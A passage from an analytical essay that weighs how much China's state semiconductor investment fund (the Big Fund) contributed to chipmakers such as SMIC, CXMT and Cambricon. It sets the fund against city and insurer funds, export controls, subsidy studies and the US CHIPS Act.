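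The table also omits bank loans, because new loans partly replace old ones. Zhu and Guo, economists at the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, offer a rough guide in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They found that research-intensive listed companies with a lot of plant and machinery raised 1.7 trillion yuan in equity and 1.1 trillion in new debt between 2019 and 2025. At that ratio, the three chipmakers would have borrowed about 14 billion yuan in 2025, and counting that debt would lower the fund's share to about 11%. The share would fall further if the table included the cash that CXMT earned to cover 24.7 billion yuan of depreciation.

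But 2025 was a good year for raising money. In 2023, when memory prices had collapsed, Phase II was investing 12.9 billion yuan in YMTC and probably about 14.6 billion in CXMT's second Hefei factory. Together, those investments were more than five times what Phase III owed SMIC South in 2025.

The fund's share was even smaller among toolmakers. Ebrahimi, a law student who writes about chip policy, estimated the new equity, grants and tax credits that Chinese toolmakers received from 2021 to 2023. In 2021 the Big Fund supplied US$0.65 billion, other state-owned investors US$2.61 billion, private investors about US$3 billion, and grants and tax credits US$0.87 billion. The fund's share of the total was about 9% in both 2021 and 2022. These figures are rough because he estimated results for unlisted companies from those of listed ones.

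Ebrahimi also tested whether other state investors follow the Big Fund. He compared their share of investment in each toolmaker in the three months after a Big Fund purchase with their share over the whole year. Their share after a purchase was 25% lower in one year, 8% higher in the next and 11% lower in the third, so he concluded that the fund's purchases are not a signal to other state investors. But three months is a short time in which to detect an effect, and state investors in a new factory usually invest in the same round as the fund rather than after it, as Shanghai's funds did at SMIC South.

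### City, insurance and company funds

Shanghai's chip fund has three phases, like the Big Fund, but is much smaller. Its first two phases have 24 billion yuan each, and the third recently grew from 0.5 billion to 6 billion, according to DQIndia's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that Beijing's city government was setting up a chip fund of about US$1.2 billion. City funds can still matter a great deal to a single company. For example, Shanghai's investment vehicles are putting more money into the latest SMIC South round than Big Fund III is.

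Insurers are a newer source of funding. In July 2026 China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced a 5 billion yuan fund for chip designers and other semiconductor companies with established research. The insurer would supply 4.999 billion yuan of it (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). The fund is about one seventieth the size of Big Fund III. Life insurers are suited to slow investments because many of their policies run for decades. But China Life is also state-backed, and it described the fund as part of its duty to support national strategy (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*).

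Chipmakers have begun to invest in other technology companies too. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) describes a 3.91 billion yuan fund in which CXMT holds 30% (about 1.2 billion yuan), a Guangdong trust company 29.4%, a Shanghai state fund 20%, an Alibaba affiliate 10.2% and the toolmaker AMEC 7.7%. Since the Big Fund has invested in both CXMT and AMEC, adding this fund to the Big Fund's investments could count some money twice.

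The announced size of a state fund is a poor guide to what it spends. Government guidance funds use public money to attract private capital into favoured industries. By 2021 China had 1,849 of them with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan, but only 26% had reached their target and only about a third had made any investment, according to Wei, Ang and Jia's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*. The Big Fund did much better at raising money. By 2025 shareholders had paid in 98% of what they had promised Phase II.

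According to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026), state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the private-equity capital that a Chinese data company tracked in China in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. If the Big Fund had never existed, its most likely replacement would therefore have been another state body. Most of the research measures the effect of state money as a whole, which is larger than the effect of this one fund.

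### Export controls, purchasing rules and memory prices

US export controls hurt Chinese chipmakers by denying them chipmaking equipment, but also helped them by removing their strongest competitors. Few buyers would pay Huawei's prices for the Ascend 950DT if they could freely order Nvidia's B300s.

Beijing has also pushed companies towards domestic chips:

- In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China.
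- In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones or cancel plans to buy them.
- The Financial Times reported the same month that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips.

Reports of these measures rest on unnamed sources, but they fit Beijing's later decision to hold back most of the H200s that Washington had approved. Unlike equity, the measures give a chip designer customers who accept immature software and help to fix it. Cambricon's revenue grew ninefold between 2023 and 2025 with no known investment from the Big Fund. Limits on foreign chips and demand for AI explain that growth much better than the fund does.

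Memory prices were decisive for CXMT. Without the 2025 increase, the company would have made another large loss, and the 2026 boom then helped it sell shares at a high price. The Big Fund didn't cause the boom, but had already helped pay for the factories CXMT needed to profit from it.

The causes' shares of the credit don't add up to 100% because chip production needs both a factory and customers whose purchases fund it. If the absence of either would have stopped production, both were necessary, and any split of the credit between them is arbitrary.

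### Studies of subsidies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has done the most detailed work on state support for chip companies. Its *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2019) covers 21 large chip firms and estimates that they received more than US$50 billion in government support between 2014 and 2018. TechNode (2019) reported that Chinese firms received 86% of the "below-market equity", which is investment on more generous terms than a private investor would offer. SMIC's total support exceeded 40% of its revenue.

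That study comes closest to measuring the Big Fund's effect, but it ends before Phases II and III. It also had to judge long-term investments after only a few years. SMIC shares that the fund bought in 2015 had risen two and a half times by 2024, so a stake that looked like a subsidy in 2018 could later look like a good investment.

In June 2026 the OECD published newer figures from a database of large manufacturers. Subsidies to Chinese chip firms reached nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022, against a long-run world average of just over 2% for the industry. The database covers grants, tax concessions and cheap loans but not yet state equity, so it would exclude Phase II's investment of about 32 billion yuan in CXMT.

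According to the OECD's summary of the same project, subsidies explain almost 60% of Chinese firms' gains in world market share between 2005 and 2023. The estimate covers 15 industries, including steel, shipbuilding and solar panels, so it can't show how much of SMIC's or CXMT's growth came from subsidies, let alone from the Big Fund.

Zhu and Guo reject the OECD's account. They argue that it overstates cheap credit by treating China's benchmark lending rate as the best rate available, although 48.8% of loans in March 2026 were priced below it. This objection is serious for steel or construction but matters less for chips, where the OECD finds fairly little cheap lending.

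Zhu and Guo's figures for SMIC are more relevant. Subsidies fell from more than three times SMIC's net profit in 2018 to 22% of it in 2025, and from nearly 5% of revenue to 2.3%, so the company has clearly become less dependent on grants. But Zhu and Guo treat equity as market financing, even though every outside shareholder in SMIC South is state-backed. Both sides of this dispute therefore leave out the Big Fund's support, which comes as equity.

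Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that China's support is substantial but not exceptional relative to the size of its market. They compared how much governments spend, which shows little about whether the spending works.

### Studies of the fund itself

Researchers mostly estimate the effect of state funds on companies with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much funded companies changed after the investment and subtract the change at similar companies without it. If funded companies go from 20 patents a year to 35 and the others go from 15 to 22, the estimated effect is 15 minus 7, or 8 patents a year.

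Two Chinese studies applied this method to the Big Fund and got favourable results. Mei, Wu and Yang, in *Research on the innovation incentive effect of the National Industrial Investment Fund*, compared listed Chinese chip firms from 2009 to 2021 and found that funded firms became more innovative and got longer loans and more credit from suppliers. Tong, Li and Tian (2024), in *Corner Overtaking*, found that the fund raised total factor productivity, which is output beyond what extra workers and equipment would explain. The effect was stronger at small firms and, after the US-China trade dispute began, at firms that depended heavily on foreign business.

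A study of state funds in general was less encouraging. Kajitani, Chen and Mitsunami (2022), in *How Do Industrial Guidance Funds Affect the Performance of Chinese Enterprises?*, listed more than 3,000 funds set up by 2018 and compared manufacturers the funds had invested in with similar ones they hadn't. Funded firms gained equity and fixed assets such as machinery, but their sales, productivity and research spending as a share of sales didn't change significantly.

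These results may all be right, because most of the 3,000 funds were local and had no special knowledge of chips, while the Big Fund could choose among the country's best chip companies. The main weakness of the favourable studies is that they overstate the fund's effect if it picked firms that were about to improve anyway. Timing also affects the results, since a new chip factory adds to a company's machinery years before it adds to its sales.

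The method can also miss benefits. Cambricon doesn't appear to be a Big Fund company, so a study of this kind would count it as unsupported, even though it gets its processor dies from SMIC, which the fund supports. In the patent example, if 3 of the 7 extra patents at unfunded firms came from better access to a funded foundry, the true effect would be 11 patents at funded firms and 3 at unfunded ones. Some of the fund's largest investments were in YMTC and CXMT, but studies of listed companies exclude YMTC, and CXMT before July 2026.

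Even a fund that improves every company it owns can be a poor use of money if the money would have achieved more elsewhere. *Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, estimates that industrial policy costs China the equivalent of about 4% of GDP a year and lowers productivity by about 1.2% by misallocating resources. These estimates are for the whole economy, and the results for chips may be better or worse than average. They also leave out the value of having a domestic supplier when foreign ones are cut off.

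### Tsinghua Unigroup and the charge of waste

Tsinghua Unigroup is the critics' best example. A leading state university owned 51% of it, and TechNode identified it as the largest recipient of government support in the OECD's 2019 study. The Big Fund agreed in 2015 to invest up to 10 billion yuan in the group. Unigroup bought chip companies quickly, largely with borrowed money, and prepared a US$23 billion bid for the American memory maker Micron. It defaulted on a bond in November 2020, when it owed around 200 billion yuan, and entered court-supervised restructuring the next year. A group of mostly state-backed investors took it over in 2022. Unigroup also gave up plans to make DRAM in Chongqing and Chengdu.

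The fund's defenders can point out that Unigroup failed mainly because of debt. YMTC and the phone-chip designer Unisoc both survived, and the Big Fund's stakes in YMTC are probably worth tens of billions of yuan. That is a fair defence of the investment in factories, but it doesn't excuse the choice of Unigroup as a national champion. There is no public account of what the fund lost on the group itself.

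Critics also cite corruption. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* gives it as one reason the earlier model disappointed, and Lee's *China's Big Fund 3.0* points to poor investment choices in Phase II.

One of the worst failures in Chinese chipmaking involved no known Big Fund money. Hongxin, a Wuhan company known in English as HSMC, promised a 128 billion yuan project for advanced chips with the backing of a district government, but collapsed in 2020 before making any. A national fund with specialist staff would have had a better chance of spotting the plan's flaws than a district government did. This is the best evidence for the claim that the fund coordinates the industry, though it is only one case.

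Coordination looks weaker in memory, where the fund owns stakes in both CXMT and YMTC while Shenzhen supports a third DRAM producer, SwaySure. Having several producers is sensible if nobody knows which will succeed, but they compete for the same scarce machines and engineers.

### Whether the fund drives private investors away

Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 2)* (2025) describes an industry in crisis as government funds overwhelm its usual way of working. SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a research summary from a Stanford centre, reports that private fund managers dislike taking money from government investors, especially central-government ones, and that the best-performing managers dislike it most.

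A study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years found another drawback. Cities with government venture funds got more early-stage investment but fewer new companies overall, because capital moved into favoured industries and away from others, according to an article on the site of ECGI, a corporate-governance research network. The study compares cities with and without such funds because Chinese funds mix public and private money so thoroughly that it is hard to classify each one (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

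*Government Venture Capital* (2026), which uses a large Chinese bank's data on individual firms, found the opposite effect at the companies that received state money. These firms borrowed and invested more, and some of the benefit reached companies in their supply chains. Investment from private venture funds had no such effect. The opposing findings are compatible, since a state fund can help a chipmaker borrow while hurting a software start-up in the same city.

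The second study applies better to factories. Few private funds could have invested US$1.5 billion in SMIC South, so the Big Fund had few private investors to displace. Crowding out is more plausible in smaller deals, such as its deal with the bonding-tool maker Tuojing Jianke.

The fund's large gains on CXMT and SMIC show that it isn't simply giving money away, but they also weaken the case that its money was needed, since private investors might have made such good investments themselves. However, the risk looked very different at the time. When Phase II invested in CXMT's second Hefei factory, CXMT was heading for its largest loss and private investors were holding back. Some of the gain is also luck, since nobody in 2023 could have counted on the AI boom to raise memory prices this much.

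### The US CHIPS Act

Pan points out in *China doubles down on semiconductor self-sufficiency drive* that Big Fund III is about as large as the US$53 billion of incentives in the US Chips and Science Act. This comparison makes the Chinese fund look relatively larger than it is, because the American law also offers loans and an investment tax credit with no overall limit, and some of the Big Fund's shareholders have until 2034 to pay.

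The Big Fund and US chip subsidies differ more in form than in total size. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new chip factory at about US$20 billion. The US tax credit began at 25% and rose to 35% for equipment that enters service from 2026, so it could cover up to US$7 billion of such a plant. The company keeps all its shares, and the government gets no direct return. If the Big Fund instead invested US$7 billion in equity, its stake would be worth US$14 billion if the plant's value doubled, but the fund could lose its whole investment if the plant failed.

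Any company that meets the rules can get a tax credit, so officials have little chance to pick favourites, but the credit doesn't give them a seat on the board. Equity costs a chipmaker more if the business does well. SMIC, for example, had to issue 547 million new shares to buy back the 49% of its Beijing plant that outside investors held. Equity is more useful to a chipmaker that is struggling, because the fund shares the losses and can't demand repayment.

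The United States paid companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Micron to build in America what they could already build elsewhere, while China paid companies to learn processes they hadn't mastered, with restricted access to tools. TSMC's grant of up to US$6.6 billion was about a tenth of its planned US$65 billion investment in Arizona. The Big Fund's phases own almost a third of SMIC South.

The difference has narrowed since August 2025, when the US government took about 10% of Intel for US$8.9 billion, mostly by turning unpaid CHIPS Act grants into shares.

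### SMIC, CXMT and Cambricon without the fund

Without the Big Fund, SMIC would probably have built its advanced plant later or smaller. In 2018 the fund's first phase agreed to pay US$946.5 million for its stake in SMIC South, more than 15 times SMIC's net profit that year. Shanghai's fund might have paid more, and by July 2020 SMIC could raise about 53 billion yuan by listing in Shanghai. So the Big Fund may have saved SMIC no more than two years.

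Those two years were unusually valuable because the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, and some of the machines it could order before then became difficult or impossible to buy. Engineers also gained the experience with 14-nanometre chips that they needed to make 7-nanometre ones. By the time Phase III invested, SMIC South was making a healthy profit, and SMIC could probably have raised the fund's US$1.83 billion elsewhere.

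Without the Big Fund, **CXMT** would still exist, since Hefei had paid for its riskiest years before the fund arrived, but it would probably have had less capacity. The fund supplied about 27 billion yuan, a quarter of the equity in two factory companies. If nobody had replaced that money and bank loans had shrunk in proportion, those companies could have afforded about a quarter less plant and equipment. That reduction is an upper limit, because Hefei or Anhui province would surely have tried to fill part of the gap. They would have had few private partners in 2023, so a delay of a year or more seems likely, and CXMT would have had less memory to sell when prices rose.

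The effect on HBM is harder to judge. CXMT's planned HBM output for 2027 needs only a small part of its wafers, so having a quarter less capacity in two factories wouldn't have prevented that output. But a weaker company might have started its HBM work later, or put it off to save money during the losses of 2023 and 2024.

Cambricon's published accounts and shareholder lists show no investment from the Big Fund, but the company relied on manufacturing that the fund helped finance. Its sales took off in 2025, after it had lost access to TSMC, and depended on dies from SMIC's 7-nanometre process. If SMIC's line had been smaller without the fund's money, Huawei would probably have used its size to get most of the wafers, and Cambricon would have had far fewer chips to sell. The fund's investments in memory can have contributed little to Cambricon's 2025 sales, because CXMT's HBM3E was still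 in testing in 2026.
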